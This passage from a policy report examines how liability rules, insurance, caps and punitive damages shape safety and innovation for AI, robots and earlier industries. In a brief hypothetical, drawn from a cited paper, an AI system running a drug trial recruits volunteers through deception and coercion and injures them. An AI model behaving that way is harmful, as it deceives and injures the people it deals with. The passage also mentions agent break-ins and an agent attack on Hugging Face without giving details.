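Liability can also change how criminals behave. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for weaknesses. Greater liability makes the bank repair its software faster, but the attacker expects this and speeds up too. The extra defence can cost more than the harm it prevents, so it may be best to make the bank pay only part of the loss. Full liability becomes best if the bank gets access to a powerful AI model long enough before the attacker does, because the bank can then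 repair its software before an attack begins. The case for partial liability depends on an attacker who can speed up, so it doesn't apply to accidents, such as a delivery robot swerving.

### Automated vehicles and damages paid to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (a 2019 working paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2020), Shavell considers a future in which every car is fully autonomous and every accident involves two cars, and concludes that strict liability would do no good. Each accident costs each owner $25,000, or $50,000 in total.

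Suppose two cars collide and each owner suffers a $25,000 loss. With no liability, each bears their own loss. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each still bears only half the $50,000 cost of the accident. Making manufacturers strictly liable changes little. They compensate the owners for their losses but recover the expected damages by charging a fee per mile, so an accident still costs each owner $25,000. A safer car that costs $1,000 more and prevents 0.025 accidents on average would save society $1,250, but its owner would save only $625 and wouldn't buy it. Owners also travel too much, because they ignore half the cost of the extra accidents that result.

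If manufacturers were liable only for cars that were not properly safe, they would build safe cars, but owners would still travel too many miles. Shavell proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state. Each owner would bear the $25,000 loss and also pay $25,000 to the state, either directly or through the manufacturer's mileage fee. An accident would then cost each owner the full $50,000, so cars would be properly safe and owners would travel the right number of miles.

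Ordinary strict liability fails only when the same people cause and suffer the accidents. If their losses differ, strict liability is no longer exactly equivalent to no liability, though Shavell finds that behaviour changes little. The result does not apply to case A, because the pedestrian has no robot and owes the retailer nothing. A retailer that must pay for the broken hip bears the whole cost of the accident, as in the 1980 model. If the retailer paid the state instead, pedestrians would also have the right incentive to limit their walking, but that is a poor reason to leave an injured person unpaid. Shavell's measure of welfare doesn't include compensation for victims.

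### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that victims who would receive no damages have no reason to sue. They propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which a careless operator pays for the harm, a careless victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful, whether or not the robot was defective. If both were careless, the ordinary rules of negligence decide how they divide the loss.

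In their model, three parties can reduce risk. The operator and the victim choose how careful and how active to be, and the manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research. They assume that doubling research spending halves the expected harm, other things being equal. If spending €1 million on research leaves €4 million of expected harm, then spending €2 million leaves €2 million of harm, and spending €4 million leaves €1 million. Research spending and expected harm add up to €5 million, €4 million and €5 million respectively, so the manufacturer should spend €2 million.

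Courts can judge whether the operator and victim were careful, so both take care to avoid having to pay. The manufacturer then expects to pay for every remaining accident, so it chooses the best level of research without a court having to assess its research. Buyers don't need to understand the technology either, because a dangerous robot costs its manufacturer more in damages and so has a higher price. The manufacturer also has good reason to build in logs that could show the operator's carelessness.

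This rule does not directly limit how much operators use their robots, since careful operators owe nothing. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to limit use by charging for it. If a robot injures one pedestrian in every five million deliveries and each injury costs €100,000, the fee would be two cents per delivery. If a manufacturer could not measure use, or sold its robots for a single price, operators would use them too much. Strangers also have no reason to limit their own activity, but Guerra and colleagues accept this because they consider it less important.

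The conclusion about research depends on operators being careful. If operators are careless in 40% of accidents, the manufacturer pays for only 60% of them and does less research than it should. The model also leaves out robots over which no human has any control, but it does cover the retailer in case A, which can maintain the robot, choose its route and respond to its warnings. Parisi has since extended the idea to third parties in general.

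### Several firms behind one system

A modern agent usually depends on more than one business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The firms initially bear the costs of accidents. The supplier still has some reason to make the model safer, because firms will pay more for a safer one. But its safety work benefits every firm, and bargaining leaves the supplier only part of the gain, so it may invest too little in safety.

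Tsoy finds that transferring part of the firms' existing liability to the supplier doesn't change how much anyone invests, because the supplier raises its fees to cover the expected damages. New liability for the supplier makes safety work more valuable, but it also makes the market less profitable, which weakens the incentive to invest. That incentive depends on the product of the market's profit margin and the accident costs that safety work can reduce. If new liability raises those costs by half and cuts the margin by a tenth, the product rises by 35%. If it raises them by only a tenth and cuts the margin by a third, the product falls by about 27%. Damages for accidents that no safety work could prevent are therefore the least useful kind, since they reduce the margin without making safety work more valuable.

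Tsoy's claim that it doesn't matter who is liable seems to contradict De Chiara and colleagues, but the two models make different assumptions. Firms in Tsoy's model know how much the supplier has invested in safety before they agree a price, while users in De Chiara and colleagues' model can't observe this investment. A developer whose customers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one won't earn higher fees for making it safer, so it has to face liability itself. An earlier model by Hay and Spier, as described by De Chiara and colleagues, supports this explanation. In that model, making users solely liable works perfectly if they can pay and can observe the manufacturer's safety investment. Few businesses that buy access to a frontier model can inspect its training, so hidden investment seems the more realistic assumption. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks.

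In case B, the developer can make the agent ask for confirmation before it enters another firm's system, and the deployer can restrict its network access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when several parties can each reduce harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be held liable for an error, while whoever designed the faulty memory that caused it cannot.

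Juries can create a similar exemption in practice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, found that they shifted blame for harm by generative AI on to the people using it. Where each defendant pays only its own share, this gives the businesses behind the system less incentive to take care. In the €50 million example, if courts catch half of careless developers, €1 million of safety work is worthwhile only if the developer expects to bear at least 40% of the blame. The study proposes making each careless deployer and user liable for the whole sum. It also found that jurors were unlikely to find an innocent deployer careless just so that the victim got paid.

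## What if the harm exceeds what the liable party can pay?

In the last section's example, strict liability makes a developer spend €1 million on safety because an accident would cost it €50 million. A developer that doesn't have €50 million has less reason to spend the €1 million. Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how a shortage of assets changes the behaviour of people and firms that might cause accidents.

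### Why a lack of money weakens liability

Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In general, a party that can lose at most *A* treats any larger harm as if it cost *A*. Shavell concluded that such a party takes up too many dangerous activities and spends too little on making them safe. For example, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, then spend too little on safety while running it. In Shavell's model, a party with very few assets takes no care under strict liability. Beyond that point, care rises with assets.

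Fault liability suffers less from this problem because taking proper care removes the threat of damages entirely instead of only reducing it. Care can therefore be worthwhile even for a party that could not pay for the whole harm. MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that Shavell's comparison assumes that care takes effort, not money. Money spent on care is no longer available to compensate victims, which slightly changes the calculation.

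### How large the fund would have to be

Suppose the developer hands liability for its system to an electronic person with a fund of €2 million, and victims have no claim on anyone else. A thin subsidiary, meaning a company that owns very little, would have the same effect. As before, the €50 million accident has a 10% chance of happening without safety work and a 4% chance if the developer spends €1 million. Whoever put up the fund can now lose only the fund (amounts in millions of euros):

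| Size of the fund | Expected loss with no safety work | Safety work plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 16.7 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 |

With €2 million in the fund, the developer saves €880,000 by doing no safety work. The work costs €1 million and cuts the chance of losing the fund by six percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the fund holds more than about €16.7 million. If the safety budget came out of the fund, the threshold would be €16 million. Under a fault rule, if courts caught every careless developer, it would be €10 million.

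These thresholds rise when cases are hard to prove. If only half of victims could prove their case, the fund would have to reach €33.3 million under strict liability. If courts caught only half of careless developers, it would have to reach €20 million under fault liability.

A fund of €16.7 million would pay the victims of a €50 million accident only a third of their losses, so a fund large enough to make the developer careful can be much too small to compensate the victims fully. The €2 million fund also encourages deployments that should not happen. The last section's deployment worth €2.5 million was a net loss to society even with proper care. A developer that risks only €2 million would go ahead without the safety work and expect a profit of €2.3 million, while strangers faced €5 million of expected harm.

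None of this applies if victims can also sue the makers, a possibility the 2017 resolution left open. The calculation also assumes that developers care only about damages. Companies worry about customers and regulators too, so evidence is needed to tell how much the loss of liability matters in practice.

### Evidence from pollution, oil wells and hazardous work

The closest match to electronic persons comes from American pollution law. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave new protection mainly to parents with subsidiaries in areas where lower courts had been readier to hold parents liable. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the change in those subsidiaries' emissions with the change at others and found that the extra protection raised toxic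 emissions by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries had not increased production but appeared to have invested less in pollution control. In an earlier draft, Akey and Appel estimated that some control measures became 12% to 25% less likely.

The Supreme Court removed the richer party behind these subsidiaries, roughly as a law on electronic persons might do for robots. The direction of the result therefore carries over well, but its size may not. The subsidiaries still had factories to lose and inspectors to satisfy, which probably explains why emissions rose by less than a tenth. An electronic person with €2 million might have much less to lose. Factories also report emissions every year, while serious AI accidents may be so rare that nobody notices a fall in safety spending until one happens.

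A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas firms to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set each firm's premium based on its safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped, possibly because it had done more harm than good. An earlier version of the study estimated that about 6% of producers left the business immediately, and that output fell by about 4% among the smallest 80% of firms.

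This is good evidence that a compulsory insurance rule can change behaviour, at least where insurers know what they are insuring. Oil wells have been leaking for more than a century, and an insurer can estimate the cost of plugging one. The benefit of shifting work to larger firms may not extend to AI agents. The big Texan drillers had better records than the small ones, but the best-known agent break-ins of 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

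Companies can organise dangerous work in ways that avoid liability. A small company, for example, can pay out its profits for years and dissolve before its workers fall ill. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to hazards that cause illness years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

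Their finding supports the objection that businesses would use robots as liability shields, particularly if registering an electronic person were cheaper than running a company. But hazardous industries differ from others in many ways besides liability, so the 20% figure is less reliable than the results from Texas or from *Bestfoods*. The mechanism also takes time, so the retailer in case A cannot dissolve in the moments after the swerve.

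### What Character.AI's claimants can expect

Victims can't collect damages from a company's valuation. Investors valued Character Technologies, the chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, at $1 billion in 2023, but much of its value lay in people who could leave. In August 2024, six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that took the founders back to Google. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, compares that sum with the $20 million that Disney agreed to pay for a licence. Disney also hired the company's chief executive in September 2026, and many of his technical staff followed.

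The bankruptcy first delays families with open lawsuits, because the filing automatically halts claims against the company. Rijo reports that the company asked the court to restate that the freeze applies worldwide, and to let it pay up to $2.5 million to vendors that store its data and run its platform. The company owed those vendors money from before the filing, as it may owe the families, but a cloud provider can press for payment by threatening to switch off the servers.

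The costs of the bankruptcy are also paid before the families' claims. The company expects to complete the sales around 31 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If it kept losing money at August's rate until then, it would lose more than $20 million after filing, while the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Lawyers and any secured lenders are also paid before the families, who would share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. Bot Mutiny reports more than 200 parties on the company's list. Families who settled earlier in 2026 are in the same position if the company had not paid them before it filed.

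Disney's $20 million buys some of the company's own legal claims too, which creditors might otherwise have hoped to profit from.

The remaining families may have a better chance of compensation from Google. The freeze protects the bankrupt company, and since *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) a reorganisation plan cannot release other parties from victims' claims without the victims' consent. In 2025 Judge Conway allowed Megan Garcia's claims against Google to go ahead. A family would still have to prove that Google shared responsibility for an app it did not run. If a law had made each chatbot an electronic person and barred claims against anyone else, the families could not sue Google.

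### Reaching parents and lenders

Shavell reviewed several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, found flaws in all of them and suspected that a combination would work best. One remedy is to extend liability to a richer party, which reduces risk if that party has its own money at stake and can control what the poorer one does. In the fund example, a solvent parent that owed the whole €50 million would pay for the safety work, because it would face an expected loss of €5 million without the work and a total cost of €3 million with it. The *Bestfoods* study is indirect evidence for this remedy, since emissions rose when courts relaxed parent companies' liability.

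Holding parent companies liable works less well against an AI start-up, which may have no parent. The law could make its investors liable for its debts, but an investor with a 1% stake has no control over testing and would then have good reason not to invest.

Another option is to shift some of the cost to the liable company's lenders. In the 2008 *Apex Oil* case, a court made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, so more of the cost fell on their creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), bond prices then fell, loans became more expensive and pollution declined among firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals concerned. A legislature could do something similar for AI by ranking injured people ahead of banks when a company goes bankrupt. Lenders would then ask about safety before lending. This would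 have little effect on companies that raise their money by selling shares.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies with few assets rarely want full liability insurance. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the fund example, a fair premium for full cover would be €2 million for a careful developer, on top of €1 million of safety work. A developer that risks only a €2 million fund has an expected loss of €200,000, so it will not buy the policy unless the law requires it.

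How careful compulsory insurance makes a developer depends on whether the insurer can check its safety work. If the insurer can, it charges €2 million to a developer that has done the work and €5 million to one that has not, so spending €1 million on the work saves €3 million in premiums. If it cannot, it charges everyone the same, and the developer skips the work. Insurance can even make a developer less careful. Without insurance, a developer with €20 million of its own would do the safety work, because it would expect to lose €1.8 million, including the cost of the work, rather than €2 million. With full cover at a flat premium, it would stop doing the work.

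The flat premium still does some good. If every developer were careless, the premium would be €5 million, and nobody would pay that to launch a deployment worth €2.5 million.

A legislature could instead require every developer to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell objects that this shuts out firms that can afford the average harm they cause but not the worst case. He gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A $2 million capital requirement would exclude an operator willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that insurance requirements can also exclude firms whose activities are worthwhile.

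### Whether insurers can price AI

By the start of 2026, insurers were trying to stop covering AI under their ordinary policies. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. In case B, the company behind the purchasing agent might discover after the intrusion that such an exclusion means the policy it relied on no longer applies.

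Specialist cover has grown at the same time. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own safety standard before it insures them. Such audits do what an insurer must do in Shavell's model, as long as they measure things that reduce accidents. The largest developers need far more cover than start-ups usually sell. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one source disputed the figure.

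Correlated risks are harder for insurers to cover than new ones. Suppose a thousand businesses each have a 4% chance of a €50 million loss. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 40 claims, or €2 billion, and the total will seldom be far from that. If all thousand run the same model and one flaw would trigger every loss at once, the insurer faces a 4% chance of owing €50 billion. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs 25 times as much money in reserve or it will be judgment-proof itself. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not an agent failure that hit 10,000 companies at once.

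Delivery robots are a reasonable candidate for compulsory insurance now because they injure people in separate accidents, and insurers have priced collisions for a century. Purchasing agents are a poorer candidate until insurers can limit or share the risk of one failure affecting many agents at once.

### Insurers who pay first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that injures people while driving itself must compensate them, and they do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to them, such as the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer may be able to recover money from the owner, but it must still compensate other people who were injured.

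The act does not cover robots on pavements. If Parliament extended its approach to them, this would close the gap in case A that arises when the builder has issued an update and the retailer has ignored it. The pedestrian would be paid either way, and two businesses would dispute responsibility for the update afterwards.

The arrangement improves compensation more than safety. The insurer has no better legal claim against the manufacturer than the victim had, so it must prove a defect or carelessness to get its money back. In the €50 million example, a solvent manufacturer would do the safety work only if it expected insurers to recover at least a third of the time. Insurers are more likely to succeed than injured pedestrians are, because they see many crashes of the same model and can afford experts. Owners' premiums should also rise for models that crash often, which would reduce the manufacturer's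 sales even when nobody can prove a defect.

### Capped liability with pooled funds

Some AI accidents could cause more damage than any single insurance policy would cover. Axios reported in October that leading AI executives and researchers believed a major incident was inevitable and would probably be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Kahn notes that the report cited no specific sources.

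Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides money in two layers. In 2024 each reactor site carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the operators of every reactor in the country would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that limit, the industry owes nothing unless Congress decides otherwise.

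The second layer gives every operator a stake in the safety of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects members' plants. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends a similar combination for frontier AI, in which the developer alone is strictly liable, the amount is capped, and insurance is compulsory.

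A compensation pool needs enough members, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, whereas the United States has more than 90 nuclear reactors. If six of those companies each promised $1 billion, the pool would have $6 billion in pledges, but an accident could bankrupt the company that caused it and leave only $5 billion. Competing laboratories may also be reluctant to let one another inspect unreleased models.

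A cap weakens incentives just as a lack of assets does. Under the €2 million limit on injury claims in Parliament's 2020 draft, a developer with billions would have had no more financial reason to prevent a €50 million accident than an electronic person with €2 million in the bank. Even the nuclear limit is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's official estimate for compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after Fukushima passed ¥20 trillion, several times the American pool.

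### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who defends strict liability for advanced AI, also considers harms that nobody could insure or survive. No court could collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of a later lawsuit doesn't deter developers from risking it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal it. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial gets too few volunteers, so it recruits participants through deception and coercion. Their injuries are serious, but the developer can pay for them. The system's deception suggests that something much worse could have happened.

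The awards could be large. Suppose a flaw carries a 1% chance of a €10 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is €100,000 from the accident and €10 million from the catastrophe. A developer with €2 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss under ordinary strict liability is only €120,000, and it will not spend €5 million to remove the flaw. To charge it for the whole risk, a court would have to add €1 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident occurred. The developer's expected bill would then be about €10.1 million, so it would remove the flaw.

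The size of the extra award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, the extra award would be €10 billion, but at one in a million it would be €100 million. The award should also count only catastrophes that the same precaution would have made less likely. For example, it should probably not count pandemics if the missing precaution was a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers.

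American law would also have to change, because punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil wants them awarded without any of these. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and this award would be a hundred times the compensation. Courts in much of Europe do not award punitive damages at all.

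The higher figure also runs into the judgment-proof problem, because a company with €2 million cannot pay a €1 billion award and so is not deterred by it. Weil would therefore require insurance, but several American states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages. Insurers would also have to guess the same unmeasurable probability as the jury.

Finally, the method works only if a smaller accident comes first and somebody sues over it. The attack on Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 was the kind of warning Weil has in mind, yet Hugging Face is not known to have claimed any damages. The prospect of a billion-euro award might have persuaded it to sue, but it would also give developers a strong reason to keep such incidents quiet.

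## What liability has done to safety and innovation

In economic models, a developer that expects to pay for accidents takes more care and gives up deployments that do more harm than good. Businesses warn that liability makes them give up useful products too. The best evidence on both effects comes from American industries where liability rose or fell suddenly.

### Research spending and medical devices

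Companies with higher liability costs have usually done more research. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers, Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability costs raised research intensity, roughly the share of sales spent on research, by 15% at the average level of those costs. The effect turned negative only when the costs were very high. The positive effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design out defects. But companies with novel, risky products may both pay more for insurance and do more research, so liability may not explain all of the correlation.

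*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), a draft of a study published in 2022, examines a case in which liability drove suppliers away. In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold materials to makers of medical implants and warned them that the suppliers were not responsible for testing the implants' safety. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which still had money, and suppliers began to leave the implant market.

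Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might explain a decline. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm that some of those devices would have done.

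They expect the same could happen in AI and robotics, where harm is hard to predict and many innovators are small enough to go bankrupt. In case A, the developer of the robot's AI model would be in DuPont's position and the robot's builder in Vitek's. But a model's developer can often prevent a dangerous action, whereas a polymer supplier can do little about the design of a jaw implant. Implants were also a small part of DuPont's business. OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse customers in a risky field such as medicine, but they could not stop selling models altogether.

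Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had narrower effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of that type to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Competitors' submissions also fell, but by less. Submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the firms' patenting and submissions for other types of device did not decline. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

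This is the best evidence that lawsuits can improve safety without permanently stopping innovation. A seven-year slowdown would be much more damaging in AI, though, where a model can be out of date within a year. Part of the delay may come from lawyers, who tell defendants to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit because claimants may treat the new design as evidence that the old one was defective.

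### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

Starting in 1971, some American states replaced part of drivers' liability with no-fault insurance. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, and victims can sue only if their losses pass a threshold. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that these limits on liability raised road deaths by about 6%.

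Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws raised traffic deaths, lowered them or made no difference, partly because states usually made insurance compulsory at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia separated the two changes by also studying states that introduced only compulsory insurance. They found that insurance led to more deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

The 6% effect is striking because drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes that could kill them. A robot's developer is in no physical danger when the robot swerves, so liability might matter more to it. But a developer also has a reputation to protect, and its decisions go through engineers and managers. The size of the effect on drivers is therefore a poor guide to the effect on developers.

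### Small aircraft

Makers of small aircraft are the standard American example of an industry that liability nearly destroyed. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes, and the paper estimates that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built planes, which crash more often. Liability for delivery robots could similarly reduce safety if it kept robots that were safer than couriers off the pavement.

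In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives shipments of 18,000 aircraft in 1978, 928 in 1994 and 2,816 in 2000. Six years after the change, the industry had regained only about 11% of its lost sales, and prices had kept rising. The experts GAO consulted credited the law with much of the recovery, but they blamed the earlier slump on recessions, the cost of flying and changing lifestyles as well as liability. Nelson and Drews therefore probably attribute too much of the decline to liability. The law is an imperfect test of liability's effect, however, because manufacturers could still be sued over a new plane for 18 years.

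Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study the people who fly the planes. A manufacturer can do little about a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from owners and pilots. Once they could no longer sue the manufacturer, they flew less, particularly at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the final estimate as a 13.6% fall in the probability of an accident. Much of that fall came from flying less, so the probability of an accident per hour flown fell by less.

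Deployers might react as aircraft owners did. A retailer that knew the robot's developer would pay for every accident might send its robots out in worse weather. This is a reason to keep careless deployers liable, but not a reason to exempt developers. Helland and Tabarrok's method holds the manufacturer's safety work constant, so it can't show whether manufacturers became less careful with new designs after 1994.

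### Vaccines

*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984. By 1986 only two companies still supplied that vaccine in the United States, and only one supplied the polio vaccine. Congress then moved claims for unavoidable injuries to a public compensation programme, but victims could still sue manufacturers for negligence.

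A tax on each dose pays for the programme. From 1988 to 1992 the tax was $4.56 on the combined vaccine but $0.06 on a version without the whooping-cough component. Taxing riskier vaccines more can steer demand towards safer ones. But every maker of the same vaccine paid the same rate, so a company that made its own doses safer did not pay less tax.

Kim and colleagues compared four vaccines covered by the 1986 law with other vaccines from 1980 to 1995. The law raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each covered vaccine but had no statistically significant effect on clinical trials. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, expanded its vaccine coverage, output of the affected vaccines rose by as much as 20 million doses a year, and companies ran about three more trials a year for each vaccine.

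Finkelstein found in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* that the three vaccine policies she studied led to 2.5 times as many new trials, but only one of them limited liability. Among the vaccines covered by that law, trials increased for whooping cough and for diphtheria and tetanus, but hardly at all for polio or for measles, mumps and rubella. The law probably kept manufacturers in business, but the evidence that it produced better vaccines is weak.

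Philipson, Sun and Goldman would exempt products from liability where the FDA already requires more testing than manufacturers would otherwise do. They argue that liability can then raise prices without making products safer. The argument is weaker for AI agents, because companies can release most of them without a regulator's approval.

### Why the findings differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. A company being sued can postpone new products and still file patents, as the device firms did. The size of liability costs also matters, since Viscusi and Moore found opposite effects when they were moderate and when they were very high.

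The most useful explanation for AI is that the effect of liability depends on whether the liable party could prevent the harm. Device makers could design safer devices, and drivers could slow down. Polymer suppliers had little control over the implants, so they left the market to protect themselves. Developers have some control over what an agent does by itself, as in case B, so liability for harm it causes that way should lead mostly to safety work. Liability for every crime a user commits with a model is more likely to make developers withdraw it from some users.

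### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's death, the company announced changes to its model for minors and a reminder for users who had spent an hour on the app. It had recently added a pop-up with a suicide helpline. In December, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18.

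OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company in August 2025. But it had announced break reminders and work on recognising distress three weeks before the lawsuit.

The timing suggests that lawsuits sped up some of these changes, but the companies were also under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them the next month. Character.AI cited news reports and regulators' questions when it closed open-ended chat to minors. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation, without having lost a lawsuit over them. Galasso and Luo note from their earlier work on CT scanners that publicity can change an industry without a court. After the press reported radiation accidents, the whole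 industry developed more features to reduce radiation.

For automated driving, regulators were a more obvious cause of safety changes than lawsuits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the San Francisco accident in October 2023. Cruise recalled its software in November to change how cars behave after a collision, months before news of its settlement with the victim. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add Autopilot safeguards after a federal investigation, well before it lost the *Benavides* case. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name Autopilot in its Californian marketing, after the state threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars.

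These examples also leave out the precautions that companies took because they feared being sued, which is how liability is supposed to work. A new safety feature doesn't prove that harm fell. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often chatbots harmed teenagers, relative to how much teenagers used them, before and after each change.

When the European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive, it cited a representative 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. They may have feared strict rules or not known which rules applied. Many businesses adopted AI despite this obstacle. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from about 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, before the new product liability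 rules applied.

### Predicted side effects of strict liability

According to Kahn, strict liability could limit open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Others expect it to favour large companies. These are forecasts, because the American strict liability proposals have not become law.

Liability seems most likely to discourage the release of open models. A developer earns nothing directly from each copy of a model it gives away, so it might stop publishing models if it were liable for all the harm they cause. The nearest precedent is Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold some open models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. This shows that a developer will keep an open model out of a large market for legal reasons, but it does not show how much liability would have the same effect.

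The prediction that liable developers will take over their customers' business depends on prices. Suppose a travel company earns €500,000 a year from an AI booking service, out of which it pays the developer €100,000 for the model, and expected damages are €300,000 a year. If the developer had to pay the damages at the old price, it would lose €200,000 a year, but it could earn €200,000 by running the service itself. It could also raise its price to €400,000, which would leave each company €100,000 a year. Taking over the service is more attractive if the developer can't tell careful customers from careless ones and so can't price the risk.

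DuPont and the other suppliers responded to the risk of liability by leaving the implant market rather than making implants themselves. AI developers already compete with some of their customers for ordinary commercial reasons, so an increase in this competition after a strict liability law would not prove that the law caused it.

Whether liability favors large companies is also uncertain. They can spread legal and insurance costs over more sales, and small oil producers lost business when Texas required private insurance for environmental damage. But victims prefer to sue defendants with money, which gives a start-up with few assets an advantage if insurance is not compulsory. In the implant study, patenting fell among firms of all sizes, and the 2024 device study covered only leading firms, so neither supports a general advantage for large companies.

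### The next natural experiments

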